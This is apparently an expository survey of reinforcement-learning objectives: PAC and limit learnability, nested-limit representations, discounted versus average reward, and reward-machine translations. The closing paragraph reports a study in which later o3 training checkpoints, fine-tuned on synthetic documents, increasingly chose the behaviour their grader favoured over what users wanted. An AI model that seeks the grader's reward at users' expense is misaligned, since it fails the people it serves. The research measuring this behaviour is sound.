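Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) take a similar approach in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. (Omega-regular objectives are a class of yes-or-no goals that includes all of LTL.) They define the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy's behaviour approaches its long-run satisfaction of the goal, and prove that the number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the other parameters. This is consistent with the 2021 theorem because the robot in the two worlds takes about 1/p steps to leave the room, so any such measure of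 time grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Another common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues, in the 2025 paper discussed earlier, learn in such environments without resets. The assumption rules out permanent traps, so the agent can recover from any mistake. It does not by itself bound the number of samples needed, because leaving a bad region may still depend on a transition with a probability of one in a million.

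An algorithm can also offer a weaker guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* cites a 2019 method by Pranav Ashok and colleagues for goals such as "reach the flag". Given a time budget, the method returns a policy and the ε it can guarantee. After 10,000 uneventful presses in the two worlds, that ε would have to be 1, which is no guarantee, but the user would at least know that the agent had learned nothing.

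The remaining option is to change the goal, most simply by adding a deadline. If the robot has to reach the goal within 10,000 steps and p is one in a million, pressing the correct button succeeds only about 1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by 0.01 instead of 1. The agent can learn this objective with a guarantee, but a robot that reaches the goal at step 10,001 now scores 0.

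## Non-computable objectives as limits of computable ones (2025)

An agent that can learn "reach the goal" only with a deadline can still get closer to the original objective by solving the problem with a deadline of 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. In the 2025 thesis, Yang generalises this by describing a non-computable objective as a program with one or more cut-offs and asking what an agent learns if it keeps raising the cut-offs.

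### Programs with cut-offs

No program can score "reach the goal, then retrace your path". But for any n, a program can check whether the robot completes the round trip within the first n steps of a trajectory w. Let f(n, w) be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The objective is the limit of f(n, w) as n grows.

If the robot first reaches the goal after i steps, retracing takes another i steps, so f(n, w) can change only once, from 0 to 1 at n = 2i. The objective is therefore computable from below, like "reach the goal". Yang's printed program needs a small repair because it starts comparing at the goal tile instead of the tile after it, and so rejects every successful round trip.

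"Repeat the round trip for ever" needs a second cut-off. Let f(n₁, n₂, w) be 1 if the robot completes n₁ round trips in a row within n₂ steps, and 0 otherwise. The objective is

lim_{n₁→∞} lim_{n₂→∞} f(n₁, n₂, w).

The inner limit removes the deadline, which leaves "the robot eventually completes n₁ round trips". The outer limit then requires this for every n₁. If the limits were reversed, so that n₁ grew first while n₂ stayed fixed, the score would always be 0, because no robot can complete more than n₂/2 round trips in n₂ steps.

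Yang's own program for this goal is stricter than its description, because it starts a new check at every step, even halfway through a return trip. Suppose a robot leaves base by a different door on each of its first three trips. A check that starts just after the robot first leaves the goal records the first return journey and the second outward one. It then requires the robot to retrace both, which would take it out through the first door again. The robot leaves by a third door instead, so it fails the check.

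In general, Yang writes an objective as k nested limits of a computable function with k cut-offs. The text of the program that computes this function then completely describes the objective.

### Finitely many limits are not always enough

Yang calls this representation universal. The theorem says that it covers every objective, except that the program may need access to a non-computable constant, which is an infinite string C that no program can generate. The proof has two steps:

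1. Every measurable function is a finite nest of limits of continuous functions.
2. Every continuous function is computable by a program that can read the right C.

The second step is correct. A continuous objective has a horizon for each precision, so a finite table can list an approximate score for every prefix of that length. C can contain the tables for all precisions, and one string can interleave the tables for infinitely many functions.

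The first step is wrong. Yang cites a rewording of Theorem 11.6 in Alexander Kechris's textbook on descriptive set theory. As Motto Ros and Pitton state the theorem in *Generalized Baire Class Functions* (2024), the Borel functions are the smallest class that contains the continuous functions and is closed under limits. The theorem doesn't imply that finitely many rounds of limits produce every Borel function.

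René Baire classified these functions in 1899. Continuous functions have class 0, and a function has class k if it is the limit of a sequence of functions of lower classes. Taking k nested limits of continuous functions therefore gives a function of class at most k. But a sequence whose members have classes 1, 2, 3 and so on can have a limit that belongs to no finite class. The classification continues through infinite levels, and *Borel sets and functions*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows that new functions appear at each level.

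A counterexample to the theorem uses a series of tests on sequences of 0s and 1s, where test n needs exactly n limits:

- Test 1 asks whether a 1 ever appears.
- Test 2 asks whether 1s appear infinitely often.
- Test 3 arranges the sequence in a grid with infinitely many rows and asks whether some row contains infinitely many 1s.
- Each later test splits the sequence into infinitely many sequences and applies the previous test to each. Test 4 asks whether all of them pass, test 5 whether at least one does, and so on alternately.

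The lecture notes show that tests 2 and 3 are as hard as any test at their levels, and the same argument works for the later tests.

Now define an objective using n, the number of zeros before a sequence's first 1. If n is at least 1, the score is 1 if the rest of the sequence after that 1 passes test n and 0 if it fails. All other sequences score 0. This function is measurable and has a short, explicit definition. But k nested limits can't express it for any k, because on sequences that begin with k + 1 zeros and a 1, it is the same as test k + 1, which needs k + 1 limits. Supplying a constant C doesn't help, because k nested limits of continuous functions still give only class k.

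The representation therefore covers the objectives of finite Baire class, given suitable constants. It covers every LTL goal, because each is a logical combination of "infinitely often" and "eventually always" goals, and a program can evaluate the whole combination inside the same two limits. The other objectives that Yang discusses need at most three limits.

### Learning a sequence of objectives

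Yang calls an objective κ limit PAC-learnable if PAC-learnable objectives κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … approximate it in the following sense. Fix an MDP and a finite set Π of deterministic policies. For every policy in Π and every ε > 0, the trajectories w that the policy produces must satisfy

P(|κₙ(w) − κ(w)| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

The printed definition fixes the MDP and Π before the sequence is chosen, so the sequence may depend on them. Every objective then qualifies, because when there are only finitely many distributions over trajectories, functions of finite prefixes can approximate any bounded measurable function in this sense. Yang's examples meet a more useful standard, in which one sequence works for every finite MDP and every finite set of finite-memory policies.

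The main consequence is that a policy that is nearly best for κₙ eventually becomes nearly best for κ. To prove it, suppose that all the scores lie between −B and B. For any policy in Π, the difference between its values under κₙ and κ is at most

ε + 2B · P(|κₙ(w) − κ(w)| > ε).

Choosing a small ε and then a large n makes this as small as desired. Since Π is finite, once n is large enough, each policy's values under κₙ and κ differ by at most η. Suppose the learner picks a policy within η of the best for κₙ. Switching from κₙ to κ lowers this policy's value by at most η and raises the best value by at most η, so the chosen policy is within 3η of the best for κ. If 3η is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best values in Π, the chosen policy is optimal within Π.

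The bound B must be the same for all the κₙ, a condition that Yang's proof does not state. Clipping each κₙ to the range of κ satisfies this condition.

With a finite set of policies, the learner can complete each stage by resetting the environment, running each policy many times and averaging its scores. For 1,000 policies and scores between 0 and 1, about 2,120 runs of each are enough to estimate every value to within 0.05 with probability 0.95. But even a grid with 20 tiles and five actions has about 9.5 × 10¹³ deterministic policies that choose actions based only on the current tile.

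The set of policies must stay fixed because a learner that could choose any policy could exploit the cut-off. For "never touch water", stage n requires the robot to stay dry only for the first n steps. For every n, a policy that walks into the water at step n + 1 gets full value at stage n but none under the real objective. Objectives that the stages approximate from below don't have this problem. For "reach the goal, then retrace your path", a round trip completed within n steps stays complete, so a policy's true value is at least its value at stage n. The learner can therefore choose among all policies and still approach the optimal value.

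Yang suggests that the results extend to compact classes of policies, such as randomised policies with finite memory, if suitable learning algorithms exist. The extension also needs a further condition. Suppose a robot can either take a sure score of 0.1 or enter a room, where it presses a button with a fixed probability q at each step. Stage n gives 1 if the robot enters the room and first presses the button after step n but no later than step 2n, counting from when it enters. Each trajectory has at most one first press, so the stage scores for entering settle at 0, and the robot should take the 0.1. But at every stage, the robot can choose q so that (1 − q)ⁿ = 1/2, which gives it a 1/4 chance of first pressing the button in that window. A learner that can choose any q will therefore enter the room at every stage.

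The extension works if the values converge uniformly, meaning that for any given error tolerance, the same stage is late enough for every policy in the class. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) notes that without an assumption about the Markov chains involved, discounted value converges to average reward for each fixed policy but not uniformly, and a best policy may not exist.

### How fast the cut-offs must grow

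If an objective is a single limit of a computable function, raising the cut-off gives a suitable sequence, because the scores converge on every trajectory. With two limits, the learner must raise both cut-offs together, as functions n₁(n) and n₂(n) of the stage n. If the inner cut-off grows too slowly, the stages can approximate the wrong objective.

Yang gives a sufficient condition for any number of limits. With two, it treats the objective as an inner step, whose output feeds into an outer step:

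- The outer step with cut-off n₁(n), given the exact output of the inner step, must converge in probability to the true score.
- The outer step needs its input only to some finite precision. The probability that the inner step with cut-off n₂(n) misses this precision must tend to 0.

With more limits, each step must be accurate enough for the one outside it.

For the objective "be at base infinitely often", the inner step produces a list of answers, where the i-th is "yes" if the robot is at base at step i or later. With cut-off n₂, the inner step checks only steps up to n₂. The outer step checks that the first n₁ answers are all "yes", so those answers must be exactly right.

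A policy with finite memory in a finite MDP produces a finite Markov chain. There is then some number M such that the expected wait for the next visit to base is at most M from every state, if a wait that never ends counts as 0. Yang shows that the expected number of steps needed to get the first n₁ answers right is at most (1 + M)n₁. By Markov's inequality, the probability that n₂ steps are not enough is at most

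(1 + M) · n₁/n₂.

This tends to 0 if n₂ grows faster than n₁. For example, with n₁ = n and n₂ = n² it is (1 + M)/n. The learner doesn't need to know M.

The first n₁ answers are all "yes" exactly when the robot is at base at some step from n₁ to n₂. With cut-offs n₁ = n and n₂ = n², the robot therefore passes stage n exactly when it is at base at some step from n to n². If both cut-offs were n, it would pass stage n only when it is at base at step n, so a robot that returns to base every tenth step would fail nine stages out of ten.

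This description also shows that Yang's condition is stronger than necessary here. It is enough for n₁ and the gap n₂ − n₁ to grow without limit. As they grow, a robot that keeps returning is increasingly likely to return between steps n₁ and n₂, and one that eventually stops returning is increasingly unlikely to visit after step n₁.

The restriction to finite memory is essential. A policy that counts steps could visit base at steps 2, 16, 65,536 and so on, each the fourth power of the last. This policy visits base infinitely often, but scores 0 at stages 17 to 255, 1 at stages 256 to 65,536, and then 0 again. Other growth rates fail on other trajectories, because "infinitely often" is not limit-computable.

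### Average reward as a limit of discounted reward

Discounted rewards provide another sequence of computable objectives. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

which is a weighted average of the rewards. As *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains, the weights fall more slowly as γ approaches 1, so this score should approach the ordinary average. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) credits David Blackwell's work of 1962 for the corresponding result about policies.

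Yang uses this sequence to show that average reward is limit PAC-learnable, but the formula and the program both set γ to 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. Nearly all the weight then falls on the first step, so the score tends to r₀. Setting γ to n/(n + 1) gives the intended limit. In the thesis's review of earlier work, Yang correctly describes γ as approaching 1.

Even with this correction, the limit exists only on trajectories whose running average converges. Finite Markov chains produce such trajectories with probability 1, so the learning result still holds for policies with finite memory.

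No single γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for every environment. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which a robot should choose a mail round but chooses a printer round if γ is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.80. The threshold is the same if we assume that the printer round takes five steps and earns 5, the mail round takes ten steps and earns 20, and each reward comes at the end of its round. The mail round then averages 2 per step and the printer round 1. In ten steps, the robot can complete two printer rounds or one mail round. Discounted to the time of the first printer reward, these are worth 5 + 5γ⁵ and 20γ⁵, so the mail round is worth more only if γ⁵ is above 1/3. If both rounds take 100 times as long, the threshold rises to about 0.998.

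Someone who knows enough about the environment can choose γ in advance. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cites a result by Yujia Jin and Aaron Sidford that gives a sufficient γ for any desired precision. This γ depends on a property of the MDP that a learner may not know.

### Earlier guarantees in the limit

Other researchers had already proved that agents can learn particular non-computable objectives in the limit. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, get a stronger result than Yang's for average reward and LTL, in work that Yang describes as concurrent. In round k, their algorithm runs a PAC learner for discounted reward with

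γ = 1 − 1/k, precision 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Le and colleagues prove that, from some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for average reward. Yang's strategy needs a similar schedule, because a learner with the same chance of failure at every stage would fail infinitely often.

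This algorithm doesn't need to be given a list of policies, because in a finite MDP some deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal for average reward, and there are finitely many such policies. The proof of exact optimality requires the learner to return deterministic policies, although the paper's definition also allows randomised ones. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and 0. A policy that takes the worse action with probability 1/k² in round k lowers the discounted total by 1/k, which is within the allowed precision, but the policy is never exactly optimal.

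To handle LTL, Le and colleagues translate the formula into a reward machine that records which transitions the robot has taken. From this record, the machine estimates which end components exist and would satisfy the formula, and it updates the estimate whenever a new transition appears. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the robot stays in one of these components and follows the prescribed actions. The best policy for average reward is then also the best for the formula. The machine can be exponentially large because it may have to record any set of transitions.

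Le and colleagues also describe an earlier, informal argument by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, whose algorithm needs to know how long policies take to approach their long-run average. If this time is unknown, the learner can try larger and larger guesses, which eventually gives an ε-optimal policy for a fixed ε.

Yang's approach covers more objectives than these, including round trips that no finite automaton can check, but it guarantees only the best policy in a set chosen in advance. If every policy in the set is bad for the true objective, the learner will still settle on one.

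### When to stop

All these methods succeed from some stage on, but the learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage. Suppose a robot should be at base infinitely often and has two policies. If it wanders, it has a probability of 0.001 of being at base at each step. If it stands at base, it has a probability of 0.01 of slipping into a ditch before each step, and it can never get out. Wandering succeeds with probability 1 and standing with probability 0. At stage n, which checks steps n to n², their values are

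1 − 0.999^(n² − n + 1) for wandering, and 0.99ⁿ for standing.

| Stage | Wandering | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Standing has the higher value up to stage 35, and wandering from stage 36 on. If the probability of being at base while wandering were one in a million, the change would come at stage 267.

No general stopping rule exists, even for choosing between only two policies, because in the two worlds with the red and blue buttons, the buttons may work so rarely that the learner stops before seeing any effect.

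*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that random sampling is not the only obstacle to computing a policy's value. It considers two simple deterministic worlds in which a policy can be any program. For a broad family of objectives that reward uncovering an unknown fact, it proves that no algorithm can approximate every policy's value to any requested accuracy. Increasingly long simulations may still give lower bounds that rise towards the value.

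A learner could stop once its policy has stayed the same for a long time, but the learner in the example above would have preferred standing for 35 stages in a row. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) tested a similar rule on a different problem, in which a program learns a yes-or-no function from a teacher and stops asking when its predictions stabilise. In one condition, the program stopped with an error rate above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials.

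The guarantee is still useful for choosing a method. In the longer version of the mail example, a learner that always uses γ = 0.9 will choose the wrong round however much data it collects, but a learner that keeps raising γ will eventually choose the right round.

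## What the results mean for writing a reward function (2021–2026)

Most practitioners write one reward function, choose a discount factor, and train the agent to maximise the total discounted reward, rather than training it on a sequence of objectives. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that a single reward function is always enough, because any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. This reward hypothesis holds for some trajectory objectives and fails for others. Even when a suitable reward exists, finding it may require knowledge of the environment that the designer lacks.

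### Tasks that need memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no per-step reward can single out the policies that a designer finds acceptable.

A version of one of their examples has two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing either button moves the robot to the other room. The robot should always press red in one room and blue in the other, but either room may be the red one, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then red and blue are both optimal actions in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore also optimal, although it is not acceptable.

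"Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason. The robot may start in any direction but must then keep to it, and a reward that depends only on the current tile and action can't depend on that first choice. A little memory solves both problems. A reward machine can record the first direction and give a reward of 1 per step until the robot changes direction.

When a suitable per-step reward exists, Abel and colleagues can find it in polynomial time. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the expected discounted number of visits. Requiring acceptable policies to have higher values than the others therefore gives a set of linear inequalities, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist.

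The designer has to know the transition probabilities, because the visit counts depend on them. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

They tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The proportion of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

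Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards can pick out that set if a policy is accepted when its total for each reward is high enough. In the two rooms, one reward can require the robot to press red in at least one room, and another can require it to press red in at most one. But a robot that chooses at random in both rooms also meets both requirements on average, even though it often presses the same colour twice.

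### The axioms behind per-step reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences between lotteries over finite histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history h has a score u(h). If the reward for each step is the change in u, the rewards add up to the final score. But this reward may depend on the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

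The same construction works for infinite trajectories if a program can produce an approximation of the score after each step and these approximations converge to the score. The agent receives the first approximation and then every later change, so its running total always equals the latest approximation and converges to the score. Conversely, if a program can compute the rewards and their total always converges, the running totals are approximations of this kind.

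Undiscounted sums of computable, history-based rewards therefore express exactly the limit-computable objectives. One such objective is "reach the flag and never touch water". A robot receives 1 when it reaches the flag without having touched water, and −1 if it touches water later. "Keep returning to base" is not limit-computable, so no such sum can express it.

Discounting narrows the class further. The earlier limit on how much later steps can change a discounted total applies even when rewards depend on the history, as long as they are bounded. For example, a score of 1/log₂(n + 2) for reaching the goal at step n is computable, but it settles too slowly for any bounded discounted reward to match.

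A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. It says that adding a step t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the score has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

This is per-step reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a factor of 1 gives an undiscounted total, and a factor of 0 ends an episode.

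The two rooms violate the fifth axiom. Under this axiom, an earlier step can weaken a preference by multiplying it by γ(t), but can't reverse it. The choice in the first room does reverse the preference in the second, where blue is better after red and red is better after blue.

Other goals violate the earlier axioms. Suppose a courier company wants to maximise expected earnings provided that the expected safety score is at least 0. A risky job earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a safe job earns 0 and scores 1. The company prefers a coin flip between the jobs to the risky job alone, because the risky job alone breaks the safety rule. But if each option is replaced with a lottery that gives the original option half the time and the safe job otherwise, the preference reverses. Both lotteries meet the safety rule, and the one that replaces the risky job has higher expected earnings, at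 0.5 rather than 0.25.

| Option | Expected earnings | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky job | 1 | −1 |
| Coin flip, mixed with the safe job | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Risky job, mixed with the safe job | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures meet the safety rule, so the company now prefers the one with the risky job. Mixing both options with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Ranking options by expected score always satisfies independence, so no trajectory objective can express this goal either.

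### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, in which a reward must rank all policies correctly. They argue that agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. Making one known policy optimal would be trivial, at least for a deterministic policy that uses only the current state, because the reward could be 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other.

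They prove that when a designer has several rewards in mind, a single per-step reward can express the overall aim only if that aim amounts to maximising a weighted sum of them. It usually cannot express the aim of maximising the smaller of two totals, for instance. Suppose a robot can serve only one of two customers, with totals of 10 and 0 if it serves the first and 0 and 10 if it serves the second. Choosing by coin flip gives expected totals of 5 and 5, so it is the best policy because the smaller total is 5 instead of 0. But under any weighted sum, the coin flip is worth the average of the other two policies, so it cannot be better than both.

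Aversion to risk causes a different problem. Someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to a gamble with equal chances of 11 and 0, although the gamble has the higher expected total. Economists model this by applying a function such as the square root to the total, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, if two per-step rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by scale and an added constant. Therefore, no per-step reward can reproduce the square root of another reward's total, except in trivial cases.

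The square root of a discounted total is still an acceptable trajectory objective. If the rewards are nonnegative, a program can compute it to any precision, so it is PAC-learnable by the 2023 theorem. The agent has to remember how much reward it has collected so far, because that affects whether the next gamble is worthwhile.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start". On a known map, a designer can list the tiles from which return is possible and penalise all the others. They prove that a single reward can express such an instruction on every map only if the instruction doesn't depend on the map. As noted earlier, functions of the trajectory have the same limitation.

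### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by which rankings of policies each can express. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first can express every ranking the second can. They consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

Discounted reward machines, LTL and average reward each express some rankings that the other two can't. A difference confined to the start of a trajectory doesn't affect average reward. LTL gives only scores of 0 and 1, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. With a discounted reward machine, a tiny change in a policy's probabilities causes only a tiny change in its value. This rules out objectives like "reach the goal", whose value can jump from 1 to 0 when a small chance of heading for the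 goal at each step falls to zero.

Arbitrary functions of the trajectory can express more than any of these three. Subramani and colleagues prove that these functions are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of a discounted total. The proof encodes the trajectory in the total. For example, if there are ten state-action pairs, we can number them from 0 to 9, use the numbers as rewards, and set γ to 1/11. Different trajectories then have different totals, so a function f of the total can give each trajectory any score.

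All the difficulty is then in computing f. A program can compute the total, so if it could also compute f, it could score the trajectory. No program can do that for "reach the goal", so f is not computable for that objective. The comparison by Subramani and colleagues shows what each formalism can express, but largely leaves open which formalisms an agent can optimise in practice.

### The water penalty

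A designer who wants a robot to reach a flag without touching water might reward reaching the flag and penalise touching water. For each penalty, Yang calculates the probability that the reward-maximising robot reaches the flag dry on the small grid described earlier. No training is involved, so any failure is due to the reward and not to poor learning.

With a penalty close to 0, the robot takes a shortcut through the water. With a very large penalty, it stays on its starting tile, because any move risks a slip. The probability of success is close to 0 at both extremes and highest for penalties between about 0.5 and 4. The useful range of penalties differs between γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9.

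A simpler case shows where the range comes from. Suppose the robot has three options:

- Stay where it is, which earns nothing.
- Wade, which means touching water at step 1 and reaching the flag at step 2.
- Walk round, which means reaching the flag at step 6, with some chance of slipping into water at step 3 on the way.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the flag and a penalty of r for entering the water. If it slips with probability q, wading has an expected return of γ² − rγ and walking round has an expected return of γ⁶ − qrγ³. Walking round is the only option that can succeed, but the robot chooses it only for some values of r.

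| Discount factor | Slip probability | Penalties for which the robot walks round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 to 7.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 to 5.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.41 to 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.58 to 1.71 |

A penalty of 4 works if the robot slips 10% of the time, but if it slips 30% of the time, the robot never sets off. The designer therefore needs to know the slip probability at least roughly to choose the penalty. A planner with all the transition probabilities could maximise the chance of success directly, without the penalty.

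The reward machine described earlier gives a reward of 1 only if the robot reaches the flag dry, so the designer doesn't have to balance a penalty for water against the reward for the flag. Staying and wading get no reward, while walking round has a positive value for every γ and every slip probability below 1. Yang's conclusion that choosing suitable rewards in an unknown environment is an insurmountable problem is therefore too strong for this example, although the robot still has to weigh success against delay because of the discount factor.

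### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a designer can avoid that second trade-off too. They look for a way to construct a reward from the states, the actions and the goal, without using the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the goal, whatever those probabilities are.

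No such translation to discounted reward exists for "reach the flag", even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The proof uses a robot that can either take a direct route, which may fail permanently, or enter a waiting room where a door to the flag may open at each step.

Suppose the direct route always works and the door never opens. A correct reward must then favour the direct route by some margin. Now suppose the direct route has a tiny chance of failing and the door has a tiny chance of opening at each step. The discounted values barely change, so the reward still favours the direct route, even though only waiting for the door now reaches the flag with probability 1.

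The changes don't have to be tiny to cause trouble. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for arriving, a direct route that works 90% of the time is worth 0.89. Waiting for a door that opens with probability 0.001 at each step is worth only 0.09, although waiting always succeeds eventually. A higher γ would make waiting worth more than the direct route here, but with a door that opened rarely enough, the direct route would be worth more again.

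### Translating goals into average reward

Average reward avoids this problem because delay does not reduce it. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step once the robot has reached the flag. The long-run average is then 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of success. For "never touch water", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the robot touches water.

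"Keep returning to base" is harder. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at base. One option has a 0.9 chance of staying at base for ever and a 0.1 chance of falling into a ditch, so its expected average reward is 0.9. Another always returns to base, but only at every hundredth step, so its average is 0.01. Maximizing the average therefore favours the first option, even though the second is certain to succeed.

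The machine could instead give a reward of 1 whenever the last visit was within 100 steps, but that rule would fail in an environment where visits come every 1,000 steps. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine that receives only labels such as "at base" fails in some environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answered yes in 2024. Le and colleagues first show that memory is necessary, using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car returns to where it started and waits there forever, so its average reward is the reward for waiting there. A car that waits there without ever visiting the station gets the same average, so no per-step reward can make the first policy optimal without making the second optimal too. A machine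 with three states can track whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one, and give a reward only while the count is one.

The general machine described earlier works for every ω-regular goal. For any policy, the average reward is at most the probability of meeting the goal, and the highest achievable average equals the highest achievable probability. A policy within ε of the best average is therefore within ε of the best probability.

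The translation doesn't preserve the ranking of all policies, which is what Skalse and Abate ask for. The machine gives reward only for one prescribed way of staying in a successful set of states, so a policy that meets the goal in another way may get none. This does no harm if the agent gets close to the optimum, but it makes the reward a poor way to compare mediocre policies.

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, Le and colleagues can avoid the machine's exponential size and make it about as small as the automaton for the goal. But no translation can remove the need for unlimited samples, because average reward is not PAC-learnable either.

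The method that Kazemi and colleagues use to learn without resets requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that the goal can still be met after any finite sequence of steps. "Reach the flag" and "keep returning to base" meet the second requirement, but "never touch water" doesn't.

Connecting the environment to an automaton can create dead ends, because the automaton may be unable to return to an earlier state even when the robot can. Kazemi and colleagues design the reward machine to avoid this, which lets a standard average-reward algorithm converge to an optimal policy. Among the policies that best satisfy the goal, they can also find one that does best on a second aim, such as saving energy. In their tests, the method learned reliably in a single unbroken run, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

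A designer can make any satisfiable goal φ meet the condition on goals by weakening it to "eventually φ". But the weaker goal may permit what the designer wanted to prevent. For example, "never touch water" becomes "at some point, stop touching water for good", which a robot can satisfy even if it wades for a year first.

### What a designer can choose

A designer whose goal is not computable has to give something up. Adding a deadline makes a guarantee possible, but late success then counts as failure, and the robot is allowed to wade after the deadline. Nothing is lost if the deadline was already part of the goal, as with a parcel that must arrive today.

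Discounting also allows a guarantee and avoids a sudden cut-off, but it fixes how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk of failure. With γ = 0.99, a certain success about 10 steps later is worth the same as an immediate 90% chance of success. With γ = 0.99999, the delay can be about 10,500 steps. A designer who knows how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid a 10% risk of failure can calculate γ from that. A higher γ requires more samples, as the example with the two buttons showed.

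The designer can keep the original goal by assuming something about the environment, such as a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. This is reasonable for a machine whose failure rates engineers have measured. It is risky in an unfamiliar environment, because the guarantee no longer applies if the assumption is false, and the training data may contain no sign that it is.

The last choice is to keep the original goal, make no further assumptions, and accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. This suits a simulator, where training can continue for as long as the budget lasts and mistakes do little harm. It is a weak basis for deciding when to move a robot out of the simulator, because the learning algorithm has no way to determine whether it has already found a good policy.

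Designers can avoid some errors by letting the reward depend on past events. For example, if the goal depends on whether a robot has touched water, the reward can use a record of that instead of a penalty for water, which relies on a guess about the environment. It makes sense to specify every way the goal depends on the past before deciding how to treat the infinite future.

### Computable but wrong

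None of these results helps if the objective itself is wrong. During training, a language model typically produces an answer of limited length, and a grading program returns a score. This reward is computable and has a finite horizon, but it may not measure what users want. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model pursues the reward or what users want. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned each version on synthetic documents to teach it that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Teaching it only about the grader would not have separated the two motives, because a model that learns that its grader favors a certain coding style might adopt the style in the belief that users like it too. Later versions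 more often chose the behavior the grader favored.
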